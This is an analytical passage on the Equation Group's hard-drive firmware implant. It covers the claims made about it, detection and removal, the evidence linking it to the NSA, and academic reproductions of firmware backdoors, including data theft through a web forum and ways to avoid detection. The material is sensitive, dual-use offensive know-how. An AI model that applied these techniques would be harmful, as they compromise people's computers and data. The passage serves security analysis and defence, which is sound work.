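Kaspersky's statements from 17 February 2015 differ in how strongly they claim that the firmware malware could reinfect a computer. The press release said that the malware could "resurrect" itself forever, and that it "may" replace a sector while the computer starts. The blog post, whose wording is closest to the evidence, said that the functions of the modified firmware "remain unknown" and called reinfection a theoretical ability. Raiu told Menn without qualification that the hardware could infect the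 computer "over and over". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, likewise wrote that the malware could reinstall itself from a hidden sector after a secure wipe.

Defenders would need a sample of the implant to answer several important questions. Nobody has shown whether someone reading the drive's firmware could detect it, or whether it would survive a genuine firmware update. It is also unclear how disk encryption or checks on the computer's start-up code would have affected it.

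Even a fully working implant would have depended on Windows. Antiy thought its main purpose was to lie dormant for a long time, while software on the computer did the actual spying and could fetch further modules over the network. If so, the active part of an infection would still leave traces in memory and network traffic, where security teams already look.

### How many victims had it

Kaspersky Lab called the module "extremely rare" and identified only a few victims, out of more than 500 for the whole group, but published no exact figure. Kamluk said the operators saved the module for "somebody very important" to avoid exposing it. He thought they were probably still using it in 2015. The company guessed on its blog that they had used it only a few times.

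Cost may partly explain this. The blog put the work at months of development and millions in investment, with new drive models and firmware constantly being released. The group also had little need for the module on most machines, since EquationDrug and GrayFish could spy on a computer without reprogramming its drive's firmware.

The number of drives that the group rewrote could be lower or higher than Kaspersky's count. Kaspersky's technical report refers to victims "targeted by this module", whereas Menn's story describes hard-drive infections on a few high-value computers. A computer can contain the module even if nobody ever rewrote its drive, for example if the operators only copied the firmware. The operators could also remove the driver when they finished, and EquationDrug could delete itself, which might leave an infected drive in a computer with no trace of the module.

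Antiy also raised the possibility that the group could alter drives during a computer's purchase, repair or maintenance. It based this suspicion on the past conduct of the countries involved and gave no example. A drive altered before delivery would never need the module on its owner's computer, so antivirus reports would miss it. But Antiy did not expect such a careful attacker to do this in bulk. By then, users were asking the company whether every hard drive had a backdoor.

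### Detection and removal

The module, nls_933w.dll, is an ordinary Windows file stored in numbered blocks, so a full wipe destroys it. The altered firmware and the hidden store survive. Some of the first reports confused the module with the implant. Threatpost wrote that no clean-up could remove nls_933w.dll from the hardware. Motherboard's *The Only Way You Can Delete This NSA Malware* (2015) reproduced a message, posted during Kaspersky's conference, about the only way to remove the same file.

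Raiu said that researchers trying to detect the implant were "practically blind", because most drives offer no function for reading firmware back. Kamluk told Threatpost that software on the computer could not detect it, but that an expert could remove the drive, extract its firmware and look for malicious code. He thought very few people in the world had the skill to do this.

Version 3.0.1 is evidence against the strongest form of the claim. It runs on Windows and reads a drive's firmware through the manufacturer's private commands, without anyone opening the computer. It also contains checks for its own implant, at least on the Western Digital drives that trulycrisp studied. A defender with the same commands could in principle make the same checks.

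These checks can't be relied on to find an implant. Altered firmware would itself answer the commands used to read it, and could return a clean copy. The checks apply to implants from around 2010, and a later version may have left different markers. No one has published a test on an infected drive. Manufacturers also now generally lock their private commands, trulycrisp notes, and unlocking them can require a secret key that only the manufacturer holds. Antiy gave the most accurate of the early descriptions when it said it had found no cheap way to read firmware back that worked under all conditions.

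According to Motherboard, a presenter at Kaspersky's conference advised destroying infected drives. Kaspersky wrote on its blog that throwing away a suspect drive is easier and cheaper than trying to clean it. When a reader of the first announcement suggested installing fresh firmware instead, Raiu replied in Kaspersky's comments that this did not always help. An update leaves some areas of the firmware unchanged, and in one case an update failed because the drive already had the latest version.

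The sample gives this caution some support, because the module could write to many separate parts of the system area and an ordinary update might replace only some of them. The sample cannot show whether an infected drive must be destroyed. Rewriting all of the drive's firmware in a laboratory might remove the implant, but nobody has had a known infected drive to test this on, and replacing the drive makes the test unnecessary.

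### What the drive makers said

Western Digital, Seagate and Micron told Menn they had no knowledge of the spying programs. Toshiba and Samsung declined to comment, and IBM did not respond.

Raiu claimed that the module's developers must have had the manufacturers' source code, though other researchers disputed this. Western Digital's spokesman, Steve Shattuck, said that the company "has not provided its source code to government agencies". The other drive makers would not say whether they had shared theirs with the NSA. Clive Over of Seagate said that the company had secure measures to prevent tampering with its firmware or reverse engineering it. Micron's Daniel Francisco said that his company was "not aware of any instances of foreign code".

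None of these statements conflicts with Kaspersky's findings. As the EFF pointed out, Kaspersky had not suggested that the makers tampered with their own drives. The module rewrote the firmware later, on the victim's computer, through commands that the makers had built in for updates and for their own engineers. Kamluk called this a flaw in the drives' design and said the makers had "left the door open". A manufacturer would have had no particular reason to notice a few altered drives among the huge numbers it had sold.

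The EFF was more critical of companies that had told reporters their products were immune to tampering. Seagate's assurance is hard to reconcile with a module that had two categories for Seagate drives as early as 2010. But a category in the installer is weaker evidence than a working attack, and trulycrisp's published test used a Western Digital drive.

That test did show how much the developers knew about Western Digital's products. The module unlocked the drive's private commands and used several that appear in a 2006 manual for one of the company's internal tools. Kamluk suspected that an insider or an earlier hack had supplied the group with such documents. Western Digital's denial was about source code, so the manual doesn't contradict it. Antiy thought a patient attacker could have worked out the commands without the manufacturers' documents, but trulycrisp found so many obscure functions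 for each type of drive that reverse engineering alone seemed unlikely to explain them.

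## Leaked documents and code matches: the link to the NSA

Kaspersky named no government, so the evidence linking the Equation Group to the NSA comes from leaked documents, anonymous former officials and stolen hacking tools released in 2016. Most of it concerns the group's tools in general rather than hard-drive firmware. The most important evidence about firmware, a page from an NSA catalogue, was public more than a year before Kaspersky's announcement.

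### The catalogue page for IRATEMONK

On 29 December 2013 Der Spiegel revealed an internal NSA catalogue of spying tools for TAO. One page describes IRATEMONK, which alters a hard drive's firmware to substitute the boot record. Schneier, who reprinted the text a month later, dates the entry to 2008. The NSA had already deployed the tool by then and listed it as ready for immediate delivery.

The older version of the disk module resembles IRATEMONK closely:

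| | IRATEMONK | Disk module, version 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Catalogue entry from 2008 | Build date of June 2010 |
| Drive makes | Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor, Samsung | The same four |
| Main function | Runs the attacker's code through boot-record substitution | Installs altered firmware, which probably did the same |
| Source of the altered firmware | A separate tool uploads it | The operators supply it from outside |
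| Hidden storage | No mention | Yes |
| Systems | Windows, Linux and Unix file systems | Runs on Windows |
| RAID | No support | No limit in Kaspersky's report |

Some overlap in the makes was likely, because any attacker would want to cover the largest manufacturers. Coincidence is a less plausible explanation for why both lists leave out Hitachi, IBM and Toshiba, which the developers had added by version 4.2.0 in 2013.

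The build dates of both recovered versions are earlier than Der Spiegel's article, which makes it less likely that somebody read the catalogue and built an imitation. trulycrisp judged the 2010 date probably genuine. If the dates are false, an imitator would have had little more than a year to learn several manufacturers' private commands and plant the imitation on victims' computers.

The catalogue page is also the best evidence of what the disk implant did. When the computer powers on, IRATEMONK can deliver its payload, an installer for other spying software, and the operators can set how often it does so. Reinfection was the purpose of the product, whereas Kaspersky's blog had described it as a theoretical ability. An adjustable frequency would complicate a clean-up, because if the drive waited through several restarts before it reinfected a rebuilt computer, an investigator who checked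 after the first restart would find nothing. However, the page is only a product description and gives no test results.

Two of the file systems on the page belong to Windows, one to Linux and one to Unix. IRATEMONK probably had to support them because its start-up code placed a program among the computer's ordinary files. If the disk implant was a version of IRATEMONK, it may have worked on systems other than Windows, even though the recovered installer worked only on Windows. In that case, replacing Windows with Linux might not have disabled the implant.

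RAID hardware combines several drives and presents them to the computer as one. The page gives no reason for excluding RAID, but a likely one is that a RAID controller sits between the computer and the drives, where it can block the drive makers' private commands. Kaspersky Lab found many of the group's infections on servers, which often use RAID, so the 2008 version probably would not have worked on some of the group's most useful victims.

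According to the page, the NSA could install IRATEMONK through remote access or interdiction. This gives some support to Antiy's suspicion that the group could alter drives before they reached their owners.

The security researcher Nicholas Weaver wrote in a comment under Schneier's post that altered firmware could hide a malicious boot record from investigators who start a suspect computer from a CD and then inspect its disk. The firmware would return the malicious record only at a cold start and the genuine one afterwards. But the drive could not distinguish a cold start from an examination in another computer, so it might give the malicious record to an investigator who had removed it. Weaver also thought the NSA's emphasis on persistence was strange, because anyone who found such an implant would know who had made it.

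The day after Kaspersky's announcement, Sean (2015) recalled Weaver's remark in *The Equation Group Equals NSA / IRATEMONK*, a post on the blog of the Finnish security company F-Secure. Sean concluded that the Equation Group had exactly the capabilities in the catalogue, which is slightly too strong because the catalogue page does not mention hidden storage. The page also contains no code or file name to compare with the disk module, so it cannot establish that IRATEMONK and the module are the same program. It is still strong evidence that the NSA had this very unusual capability two years before the older module's build date.

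Another document may describe a forerunner of the hidden storage. In a comment on Kaspersky's announcement, a reader called lynx quoted from what they said was a 2006 list of NSA intern projects, also published by Der Spiegel. One project was to modify a drive's firmware so that it reported only half of its capacity and kept the rest for covert storage. The reader thought Kaspersky had found the result of this project after the NSA had spent eight years on it, but the catalogue listed IRATEMONK as already deployed in 2008. The design is also different. The recovered module used small parts of the system area, which would be much harder to notice than the loss of half the drive's capacity. If the quotation is accurate, it is evidence of an early interest in the idea but not of the module's origin.

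### Codenames in the malware

The Equation Group's developers left several codenames in their programs. One of them, GROK, also appears in documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who gave many of the agency's files to journalists in 2013. According to The Intercept's *Researchers Find ‘Astonishing’ Malware Linked to NSA Spying* (2015), the site had reported a year earlier on an NSA tool called GROK that recorded keystrokes. The GROK module that Kaspersky Lab found also records keystrokes and has many other functions. Its build date is August 2011, well before the name became public.

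"Grok" is old programmers' slang for understanding something thoroughly, so two teams could easily have chosen the name independently, though it is less likely that both would have given it to a keylogger. Researchers could not settle the question by comparing the programs, because no complete copy of the NSA's hacking software was public in 2015.

Other names are similar but not identical. The Intercept compared two names from the malware with the NSA codenames STRAIGHTBIZARRE and FOXACID. It misspelled one of the malware's names, STRAITACID in Kaspersky's list, as STRAIGHTACID. The resemblance does not depend on this error, because the IRATEMONK page also uses the shorter spelling in STRAITBAZZARE, one of two tools that could help install the firmware. A shared prefix is weaker evidence than a shared name, since outsiders do not know how the NSA chose its codenames or who else used them.

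The dated text strings that Kaspersky used to estimate the infection rate also record the time of day, in a time zone four hours behind Coordinated Universal Time. In the summer and early autumn of 2008, the east coast of the United States, where the NSA has its headquarters, was on this time. So were parts of Canada, the Caribbean and South America, and a developer can set a computer to any time zone. The time zone is consistent with the NSA but would prove little without the other evidence.

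### The former officials who spoke to Reuters

A Reuters story published the day of Kaspersky's announcement attributed the tools to the NSA, which Kaspersky had not done. One source, a former employee of the agency, told Menn that Kaspersky had got its analysis right and that current staff rated the spying programs as highly as Stuxnet. A second source, a former intelligence operative, confirmed that the NSA had found a way to hide spyware in hard drives but did not know which operations used it.

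Menn did not name either person, so readers cannot judge how they knew. The first statement was potentially more important than the second because it concerned the malware that Kaspersky had found. But Kaspersky had not accused the NSA, and the story does not make clear which parts of the company's analysis the former employee was confirming. The second statement added little to the IRATEMONK page, which was already public. It is reasonable to treat both statements as support for the documents, but they would not be enough alone.

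Vincent Liu, another former NSA analyst and by then a partner at the security consultancy Bishop Fox, spoke to Menn on the record about how the developers might have learned so much about the drives. He said a government agency could demand a product's source code for a security evaluation before buying the product. The NSA usually carried out these evaluations, and Liu thought it a small step to assume that it kept the code. Other former operatives said the agency could also ask a company for code directly or pose as a software developer to get it. Nobody has shown that the NSA obtained the drive makers' code, and Western Digital denied having supplied any.

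### The Shadow Brokers leak

On 13 August 2016 the Shadow Brokers, a previously unknown group, published two encrypted archives that it said it had stolen from the Equation Group. It gave away the password to one and put the other up for auction, asking for a million bitcoin, about a fifteenth of all the bitcoin then in circulation. Kaspersky's *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in ‘ShadowBrokers’ dump connects them to Equation malware* describes the free archive as nearly 300 megabytes of tools and exploits for firewalls, the devices that filter traffic entering and leaving a network. The newest file dated from October 2013.

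The Shadow Brokers offered no technical proof of where the files came from. Schneier's *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* quotes an analysis by Weaver, who thought the files were authentic because of their quantity and quality. The archive held what looked like eight exploits, along with server scripts, help text and five versions of one set of implants. Some of the names matched names in the Snowden documents. The firewall maker Cisco then found that the exploits against its products used several flaws it had fixed years earlier. They also used one it had not known about, so a forger would have had to give away a working zero-day to make the archive convincing.

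This was good evidence that the tools came from capable attackers, but not that those attackers worked for the NSA. As a better test, Schneier proposed looking for the leaked codenames in Snowden documents that journalists had not yet published.

Three days later, The Intercept (2016) reported a match of this kind. A leaked tool called SECONDDATE intercepts web requests and redirects the victim's browser to a server designed to infect the computer. The Intercept had an unpublished draft of a top-secret NSA manual, 31 pages long and written no earlier than 2010, with instructions for operators to label SECONDDATE infections with a 16-character identifier. The same identifier appears in 14 of the leaked files, including the SECONDDATE program.

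The identifier contains each of the sixteen hexadecimal digits once, the even ones first and then the odd ones, and another programmer might well think of the same pattern. But it would be very hard to explain by chance why it appears in a program with the same name and function as the one in the manual. A forger could not have copied it from the manual, which The Intercept had not yet released. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called a coincidence unlikely, and the security researcher Matt Suiche ruled one out.

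The Snowden documents also include an April 2013 presentation that describes successful attacks with the SECONDDATE tool on Pakistan's National Telecommunications Corporation and on an internet provider in Lebanon. Together with the identifier, this leaves little doubt that the leaked tools belonged to the NSA. This evidence does not by itself connect the tools to the malware that Kaspersky had found on victims' computers. Researchers made that connection largely by comparing encryption code.

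### The encryption match

RC5 and RC6 are encryption methods that the cryptographer Ronald Rivest designed in 1994 and 1998. Both begin by filling a table with numbers that the program later mixes with the secret key. The first entry is a fixed constant, and the program calculates each later entry by adding a second constant to the previous entry. Published versions of the code add the hexadecimal number 0x9E3779B9, while the Equation Group's malware subtracts 0x61C88647.

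Both methods produce the same table. Each entry occupies 32 bits, so a result that goes past the end of the range starts again from the beginning, as the hours do on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, moving back five hours has the same effect as moving forward seven, because five and seven add up to twelve. The two constants are 2,654,435,769 and 1,640,531,527 in ordinary decimal notation, and they add up to 4,294,967,296, which is 2 to the power 32. For any table entry S, therefore:

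S − 0x61C88647 ≡ S + 0x9E3779B9 (mod 2³²)

The encryption is no stronger or weaker, and only the instructions in the compiled program differ. (Compiling is the translation of a programmer's source code into instructions for the processor.)

By 2015 Kaspersky Lab had found 20 compiled versions of this code in the Equation Group's malware. It counted 347 instances in the Shadow Brokers' free archive, but many were copies, leaving 24 distinct forms to compare with the 20. The company said it had seen this implementation of RC6 only in Equation Group malware, and concluded with a high degree of confidence that the leaked tools and the malware were related.

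A reader named Evgeny Yakovlev pointed out in the comments that GCC, a widely used compiler, sometimes replaces an addition with an equivalent subtraction, and he linked to the change in GCC's code that introduced this. If GCC did so here, any programmer who compiled the published version of RC6 could end up with the Equation Group's supposedly distinctive form.

The arithmetic supports the objection. A 32-bit processor can treat numbers in the upper half of the range as negative, and 0x9E3779B9 then stands for −1,640,531,527. A compiler that avoids negative constants would replace the addition with a subtraction of 1,640,531,527, which is 0x61C88647. Both constants need the full 32 bits, so Yakovlev's explanation that the subtraction takes up less space cannot be right in this case, but a compiler could still make the change.

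Kaspersky had tried to measure how rare the subtraction was by searching Google for each version of the constant, together with the constant for the first entry. The subtracting version returned barely two pages of results, against about 2,500 results for the adding version. But Google mostly indexes text, so the results reflect how programmers write and discuss the code and are a poor measure of how often compilers produce the subtraction in finished programs.

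Regin weakens the match further, because its RC5 code uses the same constants. Kaspersky Lab believes that a different group made Regin, partly because its code sets up the first constant with a different instruction and some computers had been infected with both groups' tools. The subtraction alone therefore cannot identify the Equation Group. The two groups may have shared code, since The Intercept had linked Regin to British and American government hacking, or their compilers may have made the same choice.

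Kaspersky's published comparison does not confirm a connection between the leak and the malware, although Threatpost reported that Kaspersky had confirmed one. Kaspersky wrote that the two sets of code shared other rare features, but it kept further details for paying subscribers, so outsiders cannot tell how distinctive those features are. The constant is consistent with a common origin for the leaked tools and the malware, but also with two unrelated teams starting from the same published code.

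### What the leak contained, and what came of it

The Shadow Brokers continued to publish until 2017. Schneier had expected the second archive to be random nonsense, but the group released its password in April 2017 and a large set of tools for attacking Windows a few days later. In *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?*, Schneier counted five sets of files in all.

None of these accounts mentions a copy of the disk module or any altered drive firmware. The first archive dealt with firewalls and routers, and the April 2017 release became known for its Windows exploits. The leak therefore ties the toolmakers to the NSA but does not document the firmware. The thieves may have held back other files or never reached the computers where the NSA kept its tools for rewriting drives.

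How the files leaked is still uncertain. Snowden suggested that an operator had left the tools on a server the NSA used to launch attacks, and that a rival had broken into it. Techdirt's *NSA Zero Day Tools Likely Left Behind By Careless Operative* (2016) describes a Reuters report in which anonymous sources involved in the investigation supported a version of this explanation. Weaver doubted that an operator would need so many versions of one tool on such a server, and thought the files came from inside a top-secret system. Investigators also suspected Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken home a huge quantity of NSA material and later went to prison for keeping it, but nobody has publicly shown that he was the source. Schneier and others suspected Russia of publishing the files.

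Attackers used tools from the April 2017 release to infect more than 200,000 computers in about two weeks. In May, the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world using one of the released exploits, although Microsoft had issued a fix in March. Nothing comparable has happened with drive firmware, as one would expect if the released files contained no tool for rewriting it.

The files leaked in 2017 included a list of driver names, with instructions for NSA operators who found other people's malware on a target computer. For a driver called fast16, the instruction was "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes how researchers looking for early malware that used the Lua programming language found a 2005 program containing the same name, which led them to the driver. The driver altered certain engineering and physics programs as Windows read them from the disk,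 so that they produced slightly wrong results. It did not touch the disk's firmware. The 2005 program also spread across networks, which could have stopped a victim from discovering the errors by repeating a calculation on another machine. It had been in VirusTotal, a public malware collection, for nearly a decade with almost no detections. The list shows that the NSA knew about fast16 and treated it differently from the other drivers, but it does not show that the agency built it.

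### The CIA's reading of Kaspersky's report

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents from the CIA's hacking division under the name Vault 7. They included a discussion among CIA staff that began a few days after Kaspersky's 2015 announcement. According to SecurityWeek's *“Vault 7” Leak Shows CIA Learned From NSA Mistakes*, the discussion's title was a question about what Equation had done wrong and how the CIA could avoid the same mistakes.

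One participant wrote that the Equation Group was a collection of tools, "mostly TAO some IOC", rather than a specific group. TechCentral.ie's *NSA and CIA may be behind Equation cyber group* (2017) identifies IOC as the Information Operations Center, a division of the CIA. If that is right, Kaspersky had put two agencies' tools under one name. The participant did not say which agency made which tool. The IRATEMONK page suggests that the firmware tools came from the NSA, since the page is from the catalogue for TAO.

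A participant in the discussion also said that the NSA had run into trouble when its programmers set up encryption incorrectly, so its cryptographers had "blessed one library as the correct implementation" and told everyone to use it. This would explain why the same RC5 and RC6 code appears in many otherwise different tools. The participants had Kaspersky's report in front of them, so some of their comments may only repeat it, but the report contains nothing about an approved NSA library. The explanation makes a common source for the code more believable than the constant alone does.

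The documents are probably genuine. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal report on the theft, calls it the largest data loss in the agency's history, but does not authenticate this discussion. The participants were writing privately for colleagues and had no obvious motive to blame the NSA falsely. Their discussion is the closest any public source comes to an admission from inside the US government.

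The CIA staff were mainly interested in avoiding detection. They thought Kaspersky had linked the tools mostly through shared code, followed by the way the operators had bought and used internet domains. They also listed reused exploits and internal names that the developers had forgotten to remove. Kaspersky told TechCentral.ie that attackers do learn from published research and that researchers treat this as a calculated risk. A newer implant from a careful agency may therefore share much less with known malware, so defenders searching for similar code would be less likely to find it.

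### Official silence and the dispute over Kaspersky

The US government has said very little in public. NSA spokeswoman Vanee Vines told The Intercept in 2015 that the agency knew about Kaspersky's research but was "not going to comment publicly on any allegations that the report raises". The agency also declined to comment to Menn, and in 2016 it did not answer The Intercept's questions about the Shadow Brokers. Intelligence agencies routinely refuse to discuss such reports, whether true or false, so these responses are not evidence either way.

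In 2015, Kaspersky noted that GROK appeared in published documents, but it did not name an agency then or after the Shadow Brokers leak.

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to stop using Kaspersky's products, citing ties between company officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that could force the company to help it. Congress later wrote a ban into law. Kaspersky denied any improper ties and sued, but a federal judge dismissed its cases in 2018. Several European governments also restricted or advised against its software. The European Parliament called the software malicious in 2018, but the European Commission replied in 2019 that it had no evidence of a problem.

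In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers working for Russia had used Kaspersky's antivirus software to steal secret files from an NSA contractor's home computer in 2015. Kaspersky said instead that in 2014 its software had detected an archive of Equation Group malware and source code on a user's computer and automatically uploaded it for analysis, as the user's settings allowed. It said that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's head, then ordered staff to delete the archive. The company added that malware that came with the user's pirated copy of Microsoft Office could have let other intruders in.

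The two accounts disagree about the date and about whether Kaspersky's software helped Russia. But if both describe the same computer, as Kaspersky said, they strengthen the evidence linking the Equation Group to the NSA. The newspaper's sources said the computer's owner was an NSA contractor, and Kaspersky said the files on it were the Equation Group's and included source code, which ordinary victims of the malware would not have had.

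Close ties to Russian intelligence might give a company a motive to expose American tools, but they would not make the tools fake. Antiy and trulycrisp examined the older disk module independently, Der Spiegel published the catalogue page without Kaspersky's involvement, and the SECONDDATE match rests on Snowden's documents. Doubts about Kaspersky matter more for the newer version of the disk module and the count of its victims, because only Kaspersky has the evidence.

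## Laboratory reproductions: what a rewritten drive can do

No one has published a study of a drive that the Equation Group infected, so the best evidence of what altered firmware can do comes from researchers who altered drives themselves. Their work also helps in judging who could build a disk implant. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky Lab thought the builders must have had the manufacturers' source code. In Reuters' *Russian researchers expose breakthrough US spying programme* (2015), the wire version of Menn's story, he said there was "zero chance" of anyone rewriting a hard drive's operating software from public information.

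Zaddach and seven colleagues had already reported doing something very close to this. They presented an altered drive at a security conference in New Orleans in December 2013, fourteen months before Raiu spoke. They used only public information and reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by examining it), and judged the attack to be within reach of "moderately funded criminals". The conference ended 16 days before Der Spiegel published the catalogue page for IRATEMONK, so they cannot have copied the idea from that page.

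Raiu's claim was wrong if taken literally, but he was explaining a tool that covered twelve categories of drive and had to work unnoticed on other people's computers. Zaddach and colleagues altered one commercial drive, and part of their firmware never worked reliably.

### One altered drive

Zaddach and colleagues kept all their malicious code inside the drive. Their firmware inspected data on its way to the platters and, if the data contained a prearranged trigger, stored something else in its place. The operating system did not change, so a check of it would find nothing wrong. IRATEMONK, by contrast, hid in the drive but used boot-record substitution to put spying software back on the computer. Once malicious code reaches the computer's memory, tools that check the operating system have a chance of finding it.

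They imagined an attack in which ordinary malware infects a computer, alters the drive's firmware and then deletes itself. They also pointed out a risk for companies that rent out whole servers. An attacker could briefly rent a server, alter its drive's firmware and return it, and the next customer would receive the altered drive. The attacker would not need to break in, because someone who rents a whole server normally has administrator rights. Wiping the drive between customers would not undo the change.

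A slowdown could reveal the altered firmware, so the researchers measured the drive's writing speed on a desktop computer. They ran the test 30 times, writing a 100-megabyte file and bypassing the computer's memory cache. The drive averaged 37.57 megabytes a second with the altered firmware and 37.91 with the original, a difference of about 0.9%. The margins of error do not overlap, so the slowdown was probably real. However, changing the cable between the drive and the computer affected the speed more than the backdoor did. With the cache on, as in ordinary use, the researchers could not tell the two versions apart.

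To detect such a small difference, an owner would need an accurate speed record for the same drive and cable from before the infection. The slowdown was small partly because a drive can confirm that it has received data before writing it to the platters. The altered firmware checked the data after this confirmation, so the computer rarely had to wait.

Reading data was harder than writing it, because to steal data the firmware has to fetch blocks that the computer has not requested. The altered drive could do this, but it became unstable when it fetched several blocks in a row. The researchers suspected a side effect in the manufacturer's code. They left the fault unfixed because they only wanted to show that the attack was feasible. On real hardware, they therefore showed reliable tampering with new data but not sustained theft of old data.

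A drive could do a lot of damage just by tampering with data. The researchers said their firmware could already recognise part of the program that checks passwords at login, as the computer wrote it to the disk, and store an altered version, but they do not report trying this. Such an attack would be a serious problem for incident response. Reinstalling an operating system consists largely of writing its files to the disk, so the drive could compromise the new system during installation without a hidden copy of the old malware. The firmware would have to recognise the right file, though, and a newer version of the program might not match.

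### Stealing data through a website

Because the real drive could not fetch blocks repeatedly, the researchers tested data theft on an emulated drive, a program that imitates a real one. They attached it to a virtual machine that ran a web forum with an ordinary database. The attacker posted a comment containing the trigger and a request for a particular block. When the database saved the comment, the drive stored the contents of that block in place of the comment. The attacker then reopened the comment, and the forum displayed the stolen data.

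| | Real drive | Emulated drive |
|---|---|---|
| Altering data as the computer writes it | Reliable | Reliable enough for the theft tests |
| Loss of writing speed | About 0.9% | Not reported |
| Fetching other blocks | Unstable when repeated | Worked repeatedly |
| Bulk theft through the forum | Not possible with the prototype | 3,000 sectors in 20.4 seconds |
| Theft of a password file | Not possible with the prototype | 40 seconds |

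In the bulk test, the attacker posted 500 comments of 8 kilobytes each and got back 3 kilobytes of stolen data per comment. Posting took 10.7 seconds, and the stolen data took another 9.7 seconds to appear. The overall rate was about 74 kilobytes a second, which is ample for passwords and documents but slow for very large files such as model weights.

The password file is small, but the attacker's program first had to find it. It made nine requests, using each answer to choose the next, and followed the disk's records of where its files were. An attacker could therefore pick out a single file without copying the whole disk.

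The attacker spent most of the 40 seconds waiting for the server's memory to clear. A computer keeps recently written data in memory and returns it from there, so at first the attacker would see the original comment. To speed this up, the attacker posted filler comments until the server had to read the disk again. The virtual machine had only one gigabyte of memory. According to Zaddach and colleagues, the filler has to be about as large as the free memory, so a server with a hundred times as much would need roughly a hundred times the filler. That much filler would be easier to notice, although a busy server might clear its memory without it.

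The researchers say that these times depend much more on the server than on the drive, so the emulation is a reasonable guide to the attack's speed. It does not show that a real drive could keep fetching blocks without crashing, which the prototype failed to do.

The forum test also shows that a drive could send stolen data out without any malware on the computer, which the Equation Group's hidden storage could not do. The web server, database and operating system were all unmodified, and the stolen data left the server as part of an ordinary web page, which a firewall would have had little reason to block. However, the method only works if the computer stores text from outsiders and shows it back to them, which an isolated file server would not do. Encryption by the computer would also usually prevent the drive from reading anything useful.

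At a 2014 conference, Travis Goodspeed, one of the eight researchers, described a different use for altered firmware. According to Vice, he said it could make a drive destroy or overwrite itself. An investigator who connected such a drive to a laboratory computer might lose the evidence while trying to copy it.

Many newer solid-state drives use an interface called NVMe, which lets the drive read and write the computer's memory directly. Computers can restrict this access, but *Pandora's Box in Your SSD* (2024) reports attacks that work from internal storage even when these restrictions are properly set up. The researchers built their own malicious drive on a cheap, open platform. Their results are evidence of what a hostile drive could do to a modern computer, but not of how hard it would be to convert a commercial drive, because they controlled their drive's software from the start.

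### How much work the demonstrations took

Zaddach and colleagues estimated that their work took about ten person-months, and compared it to the work behind a large botnet (a network of infected computers under one attacker's control). Some of that time went into debugging. The drive's processor lacked the usual features for following a program as it runs, so the team had to write its own tool. Goodspeed told Vice that the team broke about 15 drives.

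Vice, which misdated the paper to March 2014, took the project as a sign that the NSA had done nothing very special. It also wrote that an attacker would have complete access to the victim's disk, but the prototype could not provide that on a real drive. The 15 broken drives are another reason for caution. Researchers can replace a drive they break, but a victim whose drive is broken by a spy may send it to a data-recovery laboratory, where staff might notice the implant.

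Jeroen Domburg, a hardware hacker known as Sprite_tm, independently altered a drive from a different manufacturer in the same year and described the work at OHM 2013, a hacker gathering. According to Zaddach and colleagues, Domburg showed that a firmware backdoor was feasible but did not demonstrate data theft. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *hacking hard drive firmware* (2026) recalls that Domburg also ran a version of Linux on the drive's controller. If so, the controller had more than enough power for a small implant.

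The parts involved are ordinary. A reader of Hackaday's *sprite tm ohm2013 talk hacking hard drive controller chips* (2013) had salvaged memory chips from dead drives to repair a router. The reader had always suspected Domburg's project was possible because the drive and router circuit boards looked so similar, but lacked the low-level programming experience to try it.

The pseudonymous security blogger MalwareTech made another attempt two months after Kaspersky's announcement. *Hard Disk Firmware Hacking (Part 1)* (2015) describes the equipment, which included a $5 connector and a $30 adapter. By *hard disk firmware hacking part 5* (2015), published in May, MalwareTech had got code into the drive's firmware. According to that post, an attacker could do this from the victim's computer with administrator rights, or in about five seconds with physical access and a purpose-made device. The five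 seconds are an estimate, but an operation that short would suit interdiction, where the attacker has the goods only briefly.

Together, these projects are evidence that criminals could afford to alter one older drive, but weaker evidence that they could build something dependable, because each project stopped at a demonstration. Most criminals would also have little reason to try, since ordinary malware can already steal files and passwords.

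### The dispute over source code

Source code would have made the Equation Group's job easier, because it is written for people to read and can reveal a product's weaknesses. Zaddach and colleagues managed without it by studying the compiled firmware in the drive. They added their own code to the maker's firmware, which continued to do the drive's normal work. This was a much smaller change than rewriting the drive's operating software.

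Some specialists doubted Raiu's argument from the beginning. Frantz (2015) replied to it on the day of Kaspersky's announcement in *Equation Group Multiple Malware Program, NSA Implicated*, a message to a cryptography mailing list. Frantz agreed that the NSA had most likely asked for the source code, but thought the agency could have reverse-engineered the firmware instead.

trulycrisp took a position between the two, that the developers probably had some internal documents or other resources from the drive makers. trulycrisp also thought that the tool had been in development for at least several years before 2010. A manual for a drive's private commands is much less than its source code, and far more people are likely to have had a copy, including repair staff.

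This explanation fits the recovered module best because the module sends commands to drives. But source code would have been most useful for writing the disk implant, so the module is not enough to determine whether the developers had that code.

The amount of work depends more on the number of drives than on the source code. Kaspersky called the ability to reprogram more than a dozen brands an "astonishing technical accomplishment". Twelve projects the size of Zaddach and colleagues' would take ten person-years if no work carried over between categories of drive. Some would carry over, however. Zaddach's team expected that moving a backdoor between models from the same manufacturer would take limited effort, and Seagate and Western Digital made almost 90% of all drives at the time.

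But the prototype they built in ten person-months could not read the disk reliably. Covering all twelve categories could easily take several times ten person-years. The NSA could fund that work with or without source code, but few moderately funded criminals could. Raiu was wrong about what was possible, but he was probably right that a small team with only public information could not have built the Equation Group's tool.

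### How AI affects the cost

A recent hobby project suggests what one skilled person can do without AI. In *HDD Firmware Hacking Part 1*, a post on the blog I Code 4 Coffee, Miceli (2026) describes trying to make a hard drive respond slowly, as part of a project to break the security of Microsoft's Xbox 360 games console. Miceli writes that the final test came after seven days of working 20 hours a day, or about 140 hours, which is a little less than an ordinary working month.

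Miceli started with three hard drives and a solid-state drive, but altered only one, a Western Digital model. Miceli could not work out what kind of processor the firmware on one of the other drives was written for, and could not find a copy of the firmware for another. The change to the Western Digital drive was meant to delay reads of one sector by a few hundred milliseconds. The test version delayed every read, by about 450 milliseconds instead of the intended 200.

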